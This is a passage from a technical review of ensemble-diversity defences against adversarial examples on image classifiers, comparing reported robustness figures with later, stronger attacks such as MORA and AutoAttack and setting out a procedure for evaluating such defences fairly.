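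Yang and colleagues used stricter tests. They counted an image as robust to transfer only if it survived all 30 attempts, and they checked that increasing PGD from 50 to 1,000 steps lowered white-box accuracy by at most 1.2 points. PGD was their only white-box attack, and they ran no gradient-free attack. At a perturbation limit of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one of three DVERGE sub-networks also fooled another, yet a joint white-box attack at the same limit reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 2.2%.

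The iterative white-box attacks in *TRS* used a perturbation limit of at most 0.02 on CIFAR-10. At the larger limit of 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy would probably be close to zero. All the transfer attacks used adversarial examples made on ordinarily trained ensembles. The results also depend strongly on the settings. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD at 0.15 ranged from 57.4% to 85.1% across eight combinations of the two weights and the radius, and the main comparison uses the best of them.

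Alam and colleagues acknowledge that PARL's white-box robustness is low. They expected this because they aimed to diversify the sub-networks' vulnerabilities rather than remove them, and they suggest adding adversarial training. PARL combines its sub-networks by majority vote, which may have masked gradients and made even these low white-box figures too high.

Even these first reports did not bear out the hope of gaining robustness without losing natural accuracy. *TRS* and Yang and colleagues used the same white-box attack, with 50 PGD steps of a fifth of the perturbation limit and five random starts, so their figures for three sub-networks are roughly comparable. At a limit of 0.01, DVERGE has 91.3% natural and 37.4% robust accuracy, TRS has 86.7% and 50.5%, and the adversarially trained ensemble has 77.2% and 69.1%. At 0.02, robust accuracy is 15.1% for TRS and 59.2% for the adversarially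 trained ensemble.

### Choices for a builder

DVERGE's white-box accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.01 rose from 37.4% with three sub-networks to 47.7% with five and 56.5% with eight, while natural accuracy stayed between 91% and 92%. At 0.03, white-box accuracy was only 10.7% even with eight. The compute needed for a prediction grows in proportion to the number of sub-networks, and some of the training compute grows faster. Every DVERGE sub-network learns from all the others, and TRS runs a separate inner search for each pair, which means three searches for three sub-networks and 28 for eight.

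The strength of the diversity term has to be tuned again for each ensemble size. Yang and colleagues found that a larger distillation limit always raised accuracy under transfer attacks and usually lowered natural accuracy, but that white-box accuracy could peak in between. For eight sub-networks, white-box accuracy was 51.9% at a limit of 0.03, 57.9% at 0.05 and 52.4% at 0.07. Tuning on transfer attacks alone would lead to a choice of 0.07. With five sub-networks and a limit of 0.07, 79% of the attacks on one sub-network still fooled a particular other one, so it helps to check every pair as well as the average. It also helps to train once with each term switched off, as the ablations of ADP and TRS show.

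Training three sub-networks for 200 epochs on one graphics card takes about 2 hours with ADP, 8 with GAL, 19 with DVERGE and 72 with TRS, calculated from the epoch times in *TRS*. On another card, Yang and colleagues needed 10.5 hours for DVERGE, 11.5 for adversarial training and 1.0 for ordinary training. DVERGE therefore takes about as long as adversarial training, and TRS probably takes at least three times as long. Anyone who has time to train with TRS and faces white-box attackers would do better with adversarial training, unless natural accuracy matters a great deal and the perturbation limit is very small.

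Diversity training has its best case when attackers cannot obtain the weights. Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of ensemble, each with eight sub-networks, under transfer attacks from undefended ensembles:

| | DVERGE | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 91.1 | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| Transfer attack, 0.01 | 85.2 | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Transfer attack, 0.02 | 76.0 | 76.9 | 80.2 |
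| Transfer attack, 0.03 | 65.0 | 74.9 | 76.8 |
| White-box attack, 0.03 | 10.7 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

DVERGE alone is the best choice up to a perturbation limit of about 0.01. From 0.02, combining it with adversarial training works better under transfer attacks. The combination has 5.6 points more natural accuracy than adversarial training alone, but is 8.1 points less accurate under white-box attack at 0.03.

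The advantage shrinks when the attacker knows which method the defender used. When the attacks started from other DVERGE ensembles, the accuracy of the eight sub-networks at 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. Yang and colleagues did not repeat this test for the other two columns. None of the five papers tested an attacker who sends queries and reads the scores, though anyone who offers a public classifier has to expect one. Hiding the weights is therefore a reason to prefer diversity training only if the service also limits queries or returns little information, and a builder should run a query attack such as Square Attack before relying on hidden weights.

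## How to attack an ensemble properly, and what is left of the reported gains

Most of the white-box figures for diversity training come from researchers testing their own defences. Other groups have since attacked the same methods more carefully. ADP's gain disappeared, GAL's shrank by about half, and DVERGE kept most of its gain at a perturbation limit of 0.01 but almost none at 0.03.

### ADP from 48% to 0%

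Pang and colleagues reported that an ensemble of three ResNet-20s trained with ADP kept 48.4% accuracy under PGD with perturbations of up to 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues used the released weights and evaluation code, and strengthened the attack one setting at a time.

| Attack | Accuracy of the ADP ensemble |
|---|---|
| Original: 10 PGD steps of 0.001 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
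| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts | 7% |
| Boundary attack added | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

None of this took a new technique, and the biggest single drop, 22 points, came from changing the step size.

Tramèr and colleagues doubted the original attack before running any experiments, because two of the reported results looked odd. At a limit of 0.02, ADP seemed more robust (30.4%) than a leading adversarially trained network (27.8%), which is unlikely for a method that never trains on attacked images. IFGSM also did more damage than PGD, although the two differ only in PGD's random start. In Pang and colleagues' results for five sub-networks, accuracy was also lower under IFGSM than under PGD, both with ADP (41.8% against 44.2%) and without it (31.6% against 37.4%).

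The small step size explains the second oddity. Ten steps are just enough to move a pixel value from the natural image to the limit. From a random start, half of the values begin on the wrong side and run out of steps before reaching the limit. Even if every step goes the right way, the values end on average at three quarters of the limit. The random start should help the attacker, but here it made the attack weaker.

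PGD had converged after 250 steps, but 7% of the images still survived three random starts. For these, Tramèr and colleagues switched to the Brendel & Bethge attack. PGD starts close to the natural image and moves outwards, whereas this attack starts from a misclassified image far away and follows the decision boundary back towards the natural image. The starting images here were ones that PGD had made with a limit of 0.15. The attack succeeds if it gets within 0.01 of the natural image. A converged attack can therefore still miss adversarial examples that more PGD steps would not find.

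### Error-correcting codes and EMPIR

Because ADP had failed, Tramèr and colleagues chose two other ensembles for the same study to see whether a different design would do better.

The first uses error-correcting output codes. Each class has a binary codeword, each sub-network learns to predict one bit of it, and the ensemble picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted bits. Each sub-network therefore splits the ten classes into two groups differently, which should make attacks transfer less between sub-networks. The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

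The designers also reported nearly 40% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, but the true figure is at most 10%. At that limit an attacker can set every pixel value to 0.5, which turns every test image into the same uniform grey. The ensemble gives the grey image one label, which is correct for at most 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. The designers had instead taken the curve as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the limit grew.

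The cause was a numerically very unstable loss computation in the code. Each sub-network ended in a sigmoid, and the program took the logarithm of its output, applied a softmax, and then took another logarithm in the cross-entropy loss. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and attacked the margin of the combined scores instead, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then ran a separate attack towards each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts each, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any of the 100 steps. This brought accuracy below 5%.

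EMPIR takes a majority vote among a full-precision network, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2-bit weights and activations. Its designers reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 PGD steps at a perturbation limit of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities and lowered accuracy to 1.5% at a limit of 0.031, less than a third as large. They point out that this loss was not the right one, because the attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks and the average also spends effort on the third. They did not refine it because the attack already worked.

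### The test procedure

These failures suggest the order of steps below. Each step comes with a symptom that readers can look for in papers that omit it.

1. Attack the whole ensemble through the combination rule that it really uses. The gradient has to pass through every sub-network and through the rule. For a majority vote, the attacker follows a smooth substitute, as in the attack on EMPIR, but counts a success only when the real vote is wrong. *Symptom:* adversarial examples from a separately trained network work better than the white-box attack, or the paper reports only transfer between sub-networks.

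2. Run the attack until accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and plotting accuracy against it. *Symptom:* the paper gives one step count and no curve, or the curve is still falling at its right-hand end. ADP lost half of its remaining accuracy between 50 and 250 steps.

3. Vary the step size. In an ablation by Yu and colleagues, a PGD variant with a fixed step left eight GAL sub-networks at 50.5% accuracy. With the same number of steps, but a step size that shrank smoothly from twice the limit to zero, it left 37.2%. *Symptom:* the number of steps times the step size barely reaches the limit, or IFGSM beats PGD.

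4. Restart from several random points. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeating an attack on each image can raise its success rate by 10% or more. *Symptom:* one more run still breaks images that the earlier runs had missed.

5. Aim at each wrong class in turn. An untargeted attack pushes towards whichever wrong class is strongest at the moment. ADP trains its sub-networks to favour different wrong classes, so the strongest one on average need not be the one on which an attacker can most easily get them to agree. Nine targeted runs try them all. On five GAL sub-networks with averaged logits, this step lowered accuracy from 22.1% to 19.4%. *Symptom:* a targeted run breaks images that survived every untargeted one.

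6. Add an attack of a different kind. FGSM, IFGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum are close relatives, and if one fails the others probably fail too. Pang and colleagues used all four, so their long list of attacks was less reassuring than it looked. A boundary attack or a gradient-free one is a better addition. *Symptom:* a gradient-free attack breaks more than a handful of images on which the gradient attacks failed, which points to gradient masking.

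7. Raise the limit until accuracy reaches zero. *Symptom:* the curve levels off above zero, or the paper stops it before it gets there. The code-based ensemble failed this test by nearly 40 points at a limit of 0.5.

8. Take the worst result for each image. With $N$ test images and a set of attacks $a$, the figure to report is

$$\frac1N\sum_{x}\min_a\,\mathbf 1[a(x)\text{ is classified correctly}],$$

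and the minimum belongs inside the sum, as in AutoAttack. If two attacks each leave 30% accuracy but on entirely different images, the correct figure is 0%. *Symptom:* the paper lists one accuracy per attack and has no combined figure.

A tester can also use the last step to decide which attacks to add. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, use a program to build the set of attacks. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and step count that break the most new images per extra step. An attack that is strong on average adds nothing if the others already break the same images. They built one set for the ℓ∞ norm and one for the ℓ2 norm, and ran them without adjustment on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. The sets matched or beat existing sets on 44 defences, and lowered the best known estimate of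 robust accuracy for 29.

Running the whole procedure first on an undefended ensemble of the same size can reveal a weak attack. If that ensemble keeps more than a few per cent accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.01, the attack is too weak to judge a defence. Carlini and colleagues warn, however, that an ineffective defence could pass every item on a checklist like this one, so a tester still has to work out what is unusual about the particular defence and design an attack on that.

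### Joint attacks and low transferability

The first thorough attacks on combined defences came before diversity training. He, Wei and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. Their attack searches for the smallest change, in ℓ2 norm, that defeats all the component defences at once. They ran it on correctly classified images from random samples of 100.

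One of their targets combined three published detectors, each of which tries to recognise adversarial images, and rejected an image if any of the three raised an alarm. An undefended CIFAR-10 network needed a change of length 0.11 on average, and the network with all three detectors needed 0.18. That is 60% more but still invisible. (It is the smallest increase over an undefended network for any combined defence they tested, so the 6% that Zhang and colleagues cite from this work is probably a misprint.)

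Attacks often failed to transfer between these detectors. Images made to fool the third detector fooled the first only 21% of the time and the second only 18%. Between the first and second, the rates were 43% in one direction and 51% in the other. The third was the weakest, and 92% to 96% of the images made for the others fooled it too. He and colleagues blame transferability for the failure of the combination, but these moderate rates suggest that a joint attack can succeed with a small perturbation even when an attack on one part usually fails on another. The same holds for the pair of linear sub-networks with gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4) discussed earlier.

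Their second target was an ensemble of handwritten-digit classifiers, with one generalist and 20 specialists, each trained only on a subset of the classes. The ensemble treated disagreement among them as a sign of an attack. The attacker added up the losses of the generalist and of every specialist whose subset included the target class, which produced images that all of these networks classified as the same wrong digit. The changes to the images were 81% larger than for a single network, but again small.

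Pang and colleagues concede that white-box attacks with larger perturbations fool their ADP ensembles almost every time, and suggest using the disagreement between sub-networks to filter out such images. They tested this filter on standard attacks, but an attacker who knows about it would add a term to the loss that favours agreement between the sub-networks, as He and colleagues did. The filter needs to be tested against that attack before anyone relies on it.

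### Why summed gradients mislead an attacker

Yu and colleagues describe a difficulty specific to joint attacks on diverse ensembles. The attacker adds up the sub-networks' gradients, but diversity training makes them point in different directions. GAL, for example, pushes them towards opposite directions. If raising a pixel value increases sub-network A's loss at a rate of 3 and lowers B's at the same rate, the sum is zero and the attacker can't tell which way to change that pixel.

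For averaged logits, this cancellation is real robustness, at least locally, because the ensemble's margin depends on the sum and moving the pixel in either direction doesn't help the attacker. Majority voting and averaged probabilities are different. Suppose the attack has already fooled A, and the rates are now 5 for A and −3 for B. The sum is 2, so the attacker raises the pixel value, which makes A more wrong and B more right. Under a majority vote, the extra error in A doesn't help the attacker because A's vote is already lost. Under averaged probabilities it helps very little, because A's probability for the wrong class cannot rise above 1.

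Yu and colleagues' attack, MORA (short for model-reweighing attack), gives each sub-network a weight. The weight is the rate at which the ensemble's margin $\mu_E$ changes with the sub-network's own margin $\mu_m$, and it drops to zero once the sub-network is wrong:

$$\lambda_m = \mathbf 1[\mu_m>0]\;\frac{\partial \mu_E}{\partial \mu_m}.$$

With averaged logits, every sub-network that is still right has the same weight. With averaged probabilities, the weight is proportional to $p_w(1+p_y-p_w)$, where $p_y$ is the sub-network's probability for the correct class and $p_w$ its probability for the strongest wrong class. With two classes, a sub-network with a logit margin of 0.5 gets about 700 times the weight of one with a margin of 8, so the attack would put almost no weight on the confident sub-networks. Yu and colleagues therefore divide the logits by 5 before computing the probabilities,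 which reduces the ratio to 1.8. The sub-networks that are easiest to fool still get more weight, but the attack also works on the others.

Otherwise, MORA is a careful version of PGD. Its loss is the cross-entropy of a mixture of the reweighted sum of the sub-networks' logits and the ensemble's ordinary output. The attack divides each of the two by its own margin before mixing them, so that large logits don't saturate the softmax. It runs 100 steps for each of five mixing proportions, then 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes, for 1,400 in total.

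Yu and colleagues also measured each component's contribution and found that the reweighting, which gives the attack its name, matters mainly for majority votes. The figures are accuracies of ensembles of eight at a limit of 0.01, just before and just after they added reweighting.

| | Averaged probabilities | Majority vote | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 1.6 → 1.7 | 1.8 → 2.5 | 2.1 → 2.1 |
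| GAL | 29.7 → 28.5 | 29.3 → 21.6 | 31.3 → 31.6 |
| DVERGE | 55.8 → 55.6 | 54.3 → 47.2 | 60.5 → 60.5 |
| TRS | 16.8 → 15.9 | 13.3 → 11.4 | 18.5 → 18.2 |

This fits the explanation above, since pushing an already fooled sub-network further gains nothing under voting but helps under averaged logits. With averaged probabilities, most of the improvement over PGD came from two simpler changes, shrinking the step size and using the sub-networks' logits in the loss. On its own, using the logits cut the robust accuracy of eight ADP sub-networks from 7.7% to 1.8%. An attacker who skips the reweighting but attacks the logits with a good step size will therefore get most of the improvement, except against a voting ensemble.

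### An ensemble can fail while most of its sub-networks are right

Yu and colleagues found that an attacker does not have to fool most of the sub-networks, contrary to the usual argument for ensembles. With eight sub-networks, fooling three was often enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and fooling two when it averaged logits.

An ensemble that averages its sub-networks' outputs can be wrong even when most of them are right. With two classes, if two sub-networks give the correct class a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.01, the average is 0.37 and the ensemble is wrong. Averaging logits makes this even easier, since margins of +2, +2 and −7 average to −1. The attacker can therefore concentrate on whichever sub-network is weakest on a given image, and only has to stop the others from becoming too confident.

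### What was left at 0.01

Yu and colleagues used released ADP, GAL and DVERGE networks. No trained weights were available for TRS, so they trained those ensembles from the official code. The table gives accuracies for ensembles of eight ResNet-20 sub-networks whose probabilities are averaged, as they say all four methods do. The "starting figure" is the accuracy they set out to check.

| | Natural accuracy | Starting figure | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA |
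|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93.48 | 20.20 | 9.22 | 3.94 | 1.32 |
| GAL | 92.45 | 56.31 | 53.39 | 37.46 | 27.44 |
| DVERGE | 91.65 | 59.63 | 59.13 | 56.71 | 55.57 |
| TRS | 73.01 | 23.64 | 18.02 | 16.51 | 15.64 |

The results for GAL show how much a respectable evaluation can overstate robustness. Its accuracy was within six points of DVERGE's after 500 steps of PGD from five random starts, but half as high under MORA. AutoAttack, the standard test, overstated it by ten points. GAL still keeps 27% accuracy, though, far more than the 1.1% that an undefended ensemble of three kept under plain PGD, so some of its gain at this small perturbation limit may be real.

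The TRS row needs more caution. The original TRS ensemble of three sub-networks had a reported natural accuracy of 86.7%, and 50.5% under 50 steps of PGD. Yu and colleagues' copies, also with three sub-networks, had 70.0% natural accuracy and only 14.0% under PGD, which MORA lowered to 7.6%. Most of the drop from 50.5% to 7.6% therefore comes from the networks being different, and these figures don't show how the original ensemble would do against MORA. They suggest that the method is hard to reproduce, which also matters to anyone building an ensemble.

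Some of the starting figures also differ from the published ones. For DVERGE with eight sub-networks, Yang and colleagues published 56.5%, which is about three points below the 59.63% in the table and less than a point above MORA's 55.57%. The natural accuracies differ by half a point, so the two groups may not have measured identical networks.

### Voting, probabilities and logits compared

The same weights give different accuracies under different combination rules. This table shows MORA's results for eight sub-networks, with a limit of 0.01 before the slash and 0.02 after it.

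| | Averaged probabilities | Majority vote | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 1.32 / 0.00 | 1.65 / 0.00 | 1.93 / 0.00 |
| GAL | 27.44 / 2.97 | 20.16 / 1.90 | 30.66 / 3.41 |
| DVERGE | 55.57 / 16.94 | 46.10 / 11.47 | 60.49 / 23.31 |
| TRS | 15.64 / 0.97 | 10.69 / 0.68 | 18.17 / 1.42 |

Averaging logits is the most robust rule for all four methods, and voting is the least robust for three. The result for voting surprised Yu and colleagues because voting forces the attacker to fool half of the sub-networks. Gradient cancellation is a likely explanation. When the ensemble averages logits, opposing reactions to the same pixel cancel in the sum, and a very confident sub-network can outweigh a fooled one. Voting loses both advantages because a sub-network that is barely wrong counts as much as one that is certain.

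Weak attacks suggest the opposite ranking of the ways to combine sub-networks' outputs. Under 500 steps of PGD, eight ADP sub-networks seemed to keep 12.5% accuracy with a majority vote, 9.2% with averaged probabilities and 3.6% with averaged logits. For the same reason, any gain from Devvrit and colleagues' switch from summed logits to voting should be treated with caution.

A tester can check an ensemble that votes or averages probabilities by averaging its logits instead, which needs no retraining, and running AutoAttack on that version. On all twelve ensembles with averaged logits that Yu and colleagues tested, AutoAttack came within one point of MORA, while on the other two rules it was sometimes wrong by ten points or more. If the averaged-logit version's accuracy under AutoAttack is much lower than the original's, gradient masking is the first thing to suspect, and the original needs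 an attack like MORA. The full MORA test on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images takes at most 2.8 hours per ensemble on one graphics card from 2017, so compute time is not a good reason to skip it.

At a perturbation limit of 0.02, 27 of the 36 ensembles (four methods, three sizes and three rules) keep at most 2% accuracy. Seven of the nine exceptions are DVERGE ensembles, and the other two are GAL ensembles of eight sub-networks. At 0.03, just under the usual test limit of 8/255, no ensemble reaches 5%. The one CIFAR-100 defence they tested did no better. It has three sub-networks, trained with a penalty on similar gradients and a form of dropout that pushes them to use different features. Its accuracy at 0.01 fell from 22.77% to 0.62%, compared with 9.19% under AutoAttack.

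### DVERGE's remaining gain

DVERGE has a real gain at the small limit. Eight sub-networks keep more than half of their images under the strongest attack that anyone has reported running on them here, or 60% if they average logits, and their natural accuracy is only about two points below that of an ordinary ensemble. MORA found much more to break in the smaller ensembles:

| DVERGE sub-networks | Published by Yang and colleagues (PGD) | MORA |
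|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.4 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 47.7 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 56.5 | 55.6 |

Each sub-network added thus buys more robustness than the original figures suggested, and an ensemble of three buys considerably less.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between DVERGE and the other methods to DVERGE's similarity to adversarial training. Their explanation, like Yang and colleagues' experiment with the choice of layer, makes the surviving gain weak evidence that diversity itself improves robustness.

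The gain is limited to small perturbations. The best DVERGE ensemble keeps 23% accuracy at 0.02 and 4.4% at 0.03. These figures date from 2022 and are still upper bounds. Scionis and colleagues built new attack sets in 2026 but ran them only on adversarially trained networks, so their results don't show how robust this family is. New defences of this kind keep appearing. *Learning from Peers*, from 2025, presents its method as a successor to ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE, and to the later LAFED, which makes the sub-networks' internal representations less alike, and FASTEN, which reuses information from earlier stages of training. For any descendant of these methods that averages probabilities, a good AutoAttack score is not enough evidence of robustness.

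### Attackers without the weights

Diversity training might still be useful against attackers who cannot see the weights, and *Beware the Black-Box* tests this directly for ADP. The attacker has some or all of the training images and can ask the ensemble for labels, but sees no scores. The attacker labels the images with the ensemble's answers, trains a substitute network on them, enlarges the set over four rounds with altered copies, and finally attacks the substitute and submits the resulting images to the ensemble. Because the substitute imitates the defended ensemble, this attacker is stronger than one who starts from an unrelated network.

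Against this attacker, ADP did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than a single undefended network, although its natural accuracy was slightly higher. The researchers had no explanation. On Fashion-MNIST, ADP and the undefended network did about equally well. Error-correcting codes also did worse than no defence on CIFAR-10, except when the attacker had only 1% of the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, they did better than no defence by 6.8 points on average.

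This attacker needs training images as well as queries. *Beware the Black-Box* leaves out attackers who rely on queries alone, on the ground that even a little random noise can stop them. It mentions that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues had tried boundary-following attacks on ADP in a 2020 benchmark. The noise argument doesn't apply to ADP, which has no randomness. Nearly every image has an adversarial example within 0.01, and repeating a query always returns the same answer, so the protection of a hidden ADP ensemble depends on how many queries an attacker can make.

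## Adversarially trained ensembles against single networks of equal size

Ensembles without adversarial training keep almost no robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, so anyone who needs robustness at that limit has to choose between an adversarially trained ensemble and an adversarially trained single network. Extra weights alone make adversarial training more effective, so the fair comparison is with a single network of the same total size as the ensemble.

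### The equal-size rule

In a fair comparison, the ensemble and the single network share

- the training images, including any extra or synthetic ones;
- the perturbation limit, in training and in testing;
- the attack, which runs until accuracy stops falling and follows the ensemble's real combination rule;
- the total number of weights, or the computation per prediction.

For a fair comparison, the single network also needs as much tuning as the ensemble. Adversarially trained networks overfit if training runs too long, and a better loss function may help one large network as much as it helps eight small ones. More weights usually mean more computation, but five noisy passes through EnResNet take five times the computation of one pass with the same weights. A builder should therefore compare networks that are equal in weights or in computation, whichever is scarce.

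Edward Grefenstette and colleagues at DeepMind came close to meeting these conditions in *Strength in Numbers*. They trained a WRN-28-10, a wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both alone and in pairs. They also trained a single network with 15 times the usual number of channels. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, so the wider network is slightly larger than a pair.

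| Adversarially trained model | Relative size | Natural accuracy | Accuracy after 500 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 84 | 44 |
| One wider network | 2.25 | 85 | 47 |
| Two networks, trained separately | 2 | not reported | 47 |
| Two networks, trained as one model | 2 | 87 | 52 |

The separately trained pair beats the basic network by three points but only matches the wider network. Comparing the pair with the basic network alone would misleadingly suggest a gain from ensembling.

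A weak attack can also make an ensemble appear more robust than a single network. Without adversarial training, an ensemble of two networks kept 38% accuracy under 20 PGD steps, while a single network kept 9%. After 500 steps, the ensemble had 2% accuracy and the single network had 4%.

### Attacking the whole ensemble or each sub-network

The pair that beat the wider network differs from the separately trained pair only in how it was trained. The designer of such a scheme chooses which model the attack targets and which model's loss the weight update lowers.

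Separate training forces each sub-network to become robust by itself. Whole-ensemble training, the joint min-max problem described earlier, requires only the average to be right, and sub-networks trained this way can do badly alone. In an ensemble of four, Grefenstette and colleagues measured natural accuracies of 49.0%, 63.8%, 69.1% and 79.1% for the individual members, with robust accuracies between 23.7% and 43.9%. The ensemble had 87.6% natural and 49.7% robust accuracy. They suggest that each sub-network is more confident on the images where it is robust, and so counts for more in the average on those images, but they did not test this.

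A defender therefore cannot drop sub-networks from such an ensemble to save computation, or fall back on a single one, without losing a lot of accuracy. Both options are easy with separately trained networks.

*Learning from Peers* attacks the whole ensemble but trains each sub-network to lower its own loss on the resulting images. The paper classes ADP, GAL and TRS as methods that attack the ensemble and update all sub-networks with one shared optimiser, and DVERGE, LAFED and FASTEN as methods that attack sub-networks individually and give each its own optimiser. It argues that a shared optimiser creates conflicts between the sub-networks, while individual attacks miss the weaknesses of the ensemble. Its experiments cannot confirm this, because the shared-optimiser methods used Adam for 150 epochs and the others used gradient descent with momentum for 120.

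The two kinds of attack take about the same compute. Each PGD step on an ensemble of $M$ sub-networks requires a forward and backward pass through all of them, and one step of $M$ separate attacks requires the same number of passes. They differ in memory and scheduling. Separate networks can be trained one after another or on different machines, and more can be added later, whereas whole-ensemble training needs all the sub-networks at once and has to be repeated to add a member.

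### How firm the DeepMind result is

Grefenstette and colleagues found that the pair trained as one model beat the wider network by five points under PGD and by two points in natural accuracy, averaged over three training runs per model. AutoAttack appeared two years later, and they ran their strongest attacks only on the ensemble of four. An attack on the separate logit margins lowered that ensemble's accuracy from 52% to 49.7%, and a version of the same ensemble that averaged logits kept 48.7%. Because they did not test the pair or the wider network against those attacks, part of the five-point gain could come from gradient masking by the softmax in each sub-network.

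Training length also affects the comparison. The researchers trained for 500,000 batches, about 1,280 passes through the data, although the last cut in the learning rate came after 90,000 batches. The wider network's accuracy under 20 PGD steps was 47% at its best step but averaged 44% over the last ten evaluations, while the pair stayed at 52%. Comparing final models would have inflated the gain from five points to eight. The table instead uses each model's best step, but they chose that step on the test images, which slightly inflates every model's score.

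Under 20 PGD steps, ensembles of four sub-networks kept 52% to 53% accuracy, practically the same as ensembles of two. There was no single network of the larger size to compare with.

EnResNet's size comparisons gave the opposite result with much smaller networks. One ResNet-44 beat two ResNet-20s when neither used noise, and training the two ResNet-20s jointly gave no advantage over training them separately. A WRN-28-10 has more than a hundred times as many weights as a ResNet-20, so whole-ensemble training may need sub-networks with spare capacity. Another possible reason is that the large single network overfitted. Neither group varied the size of the sub-networks while keeping the training method fixed, so the question is open.

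### Eight separately trained networks

Saligrama and Leclerc (2020), in *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context*, averaged up to 16 ResNet-18s that were adversarially trained separately and differed only in their random starting weights. They limited perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, so their accuracies are not comparable with those at 8/255.

| Number of ResNet-18s | Robust accuracy | Gain over one network | Natural accuracy |
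|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.73 | – | 88.30 |
| 2 | 71.19 | +2.46 | 88.92 |
| 4 | 72.53 | +3.80 | 89.07 |
| 8 | 73.08 | +4.35 | 89.36 |
| 16 | 73.37 | +4.64 | 89.18 |

The second network adds 2.5 points of robust accuracy, and the last eight together add 0.3. We would expect this from averaging, which removes random differences between training runs but leaves the variance that the networks share.

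They then used the gain to raise natural accuracy. A network trained at a perturbation limit of 0.22 has 92.86% natural accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 59.47% against perturbations of up to 0.5. An ensemble of eight such networks reaches 68.79% robust accuracy, the same as one network trained at the full limit of 0.5, and has 93.95% natural accuracy, compared with 88.30% for the single network. A builder who already has enough robustness can therefore gain natural accuracy by training the sub-networks at about half the target limit.

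The study used PGD rather than AutoAttack and reports the best configuration from five runs. It also compared eight ResNet-18s, with about 90 million weights in total, to a baseline with 11 million. In the DeepMind experiment, a separately trained pair gained about as much over one network as the pair does here, but that gain disappeared against a wider network. The gain here might also disappear in such a comparison.

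### iGAT: sharing out the hardest attacks

Later methods come with AutoAttack results but still no single network of the same size. Deng and Mu used their theorem about two-network ensembles to motivate a training method called iGAT, short for interactive global adversarial training. It takes sub-networks that have already learned by some other ensemble method and trains them further:

1. PGD attacks the whole ensemble and produces images that are hard for all the sub-networks together.
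2. For each image, the method ranks the sub-networks by the probability they give the correct class, and assigns the image to one of them at random, with a chance of $2^{N-r}/(2^N-1)$ for the sub-network of rank $r$ among $N$. With eight, the best gets half of these images and the worst 0.4%.
3. A penalty applies whenever the ensemble is wrong. It lowers the highest probability that any sub-network gives to any class.

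Each sub-network trains on the attacks it already handles best, because the theorem requires sub-networks that classify some of the hard images correctly and with high confidence. The table shows AutoAttack results at 8/255 for eight ResNet-20s with averaged probabilities. Each result is the mean of five runs.

| Starting method | Natural accuracy, before → after iGAT | AutoAttack, before → after iGAT |
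|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.14 → 84.96 | 35.53 → 40.36 |
| DVERGE | 85.12 → 85.48 | 39.20 → 39.48 |
| CLDL, which diversifies outputs and gradients | 84.15 → 85.05 | 37.04 → 37.14 |
| SoE, which lets the most confident sub-network answer | 82.19 → 81.05 | 32.68 → 34.50 |

Only ADP improves by a large amount. The paper's headline gain of up to 17% is the relative increase in ADP's accuracy under 20-step PGD, from 39.63% to 46.27%, or 6.6 points. Under AutoAttack, ADP gains 4.8 points. On CIFAR-100, CLDL lost about a point under AutoAttack.

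In an ablation, the full method reached 46.25% accuracy under PGD. Accuracy was 42.60% when images were assigned at random and 42.32% when the penalty was removed, so each part seems to depend on the other.

The main iGAT results include no single network. The ensembles of eight ResNet-20s have 2.2 million weights, and the best is only about five percentage points more accurate under AutoAttack than a single ResNet-20 from a different group, which reached 34.95%. Five noisy ResNet-20s, with 1.35 million weights, reached 45.56% under the version of AutoAttack for random models. These comparisons mix different training recipes, but they don't suggest that an iGAT ensemble would beat a single network of 2.2 million weights.

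### Collaborative ensemble adversarial training

*Learning from Peers*, from September 2025, reports much higher figures with fewer weights. Its method starts from the idea that the ensemble is most likely to fail on images where its sub-networks disagree. With three sub-networks $a$, $b$ and $c$, let $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the probabilities that $b$ and $c$ give the correct class of an attacked image $\tilde x$. While training $a$, the method adds to the cross-entropy loss the term

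$$\mu\, e^{\mu|h_b-h_c|}\,\big|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\big|^2,$$

which penalises $a$ for changing its answer under attack, most of all where $b$ and $c$ disagree. With $\mu = 5$, $h_b = 0.9$ and $h_c = 0.2$, the exponential factor is about 33. Where $b$ and $c$ agree, it is 1. A similar term with a weight $\lambda$ pulls $a$ towards the correct answer on natural images.

The researchers measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. An ensemble of three ResNet-20s had 51.75% robust and 85.74% natural accuracy. DVERGE had 44.27% robust accuracy, and FASTEN, the best rival, had 47.71%. A different choice of weights gave the ensemble 89.14% natural and 46.74% robust accuracy. Two ensembles with about a third more parameters, one of four ResNet-20s and one of a ResNet-20, a ResNet-26 and a ResNet-32, reached about 53% robust accuracy.

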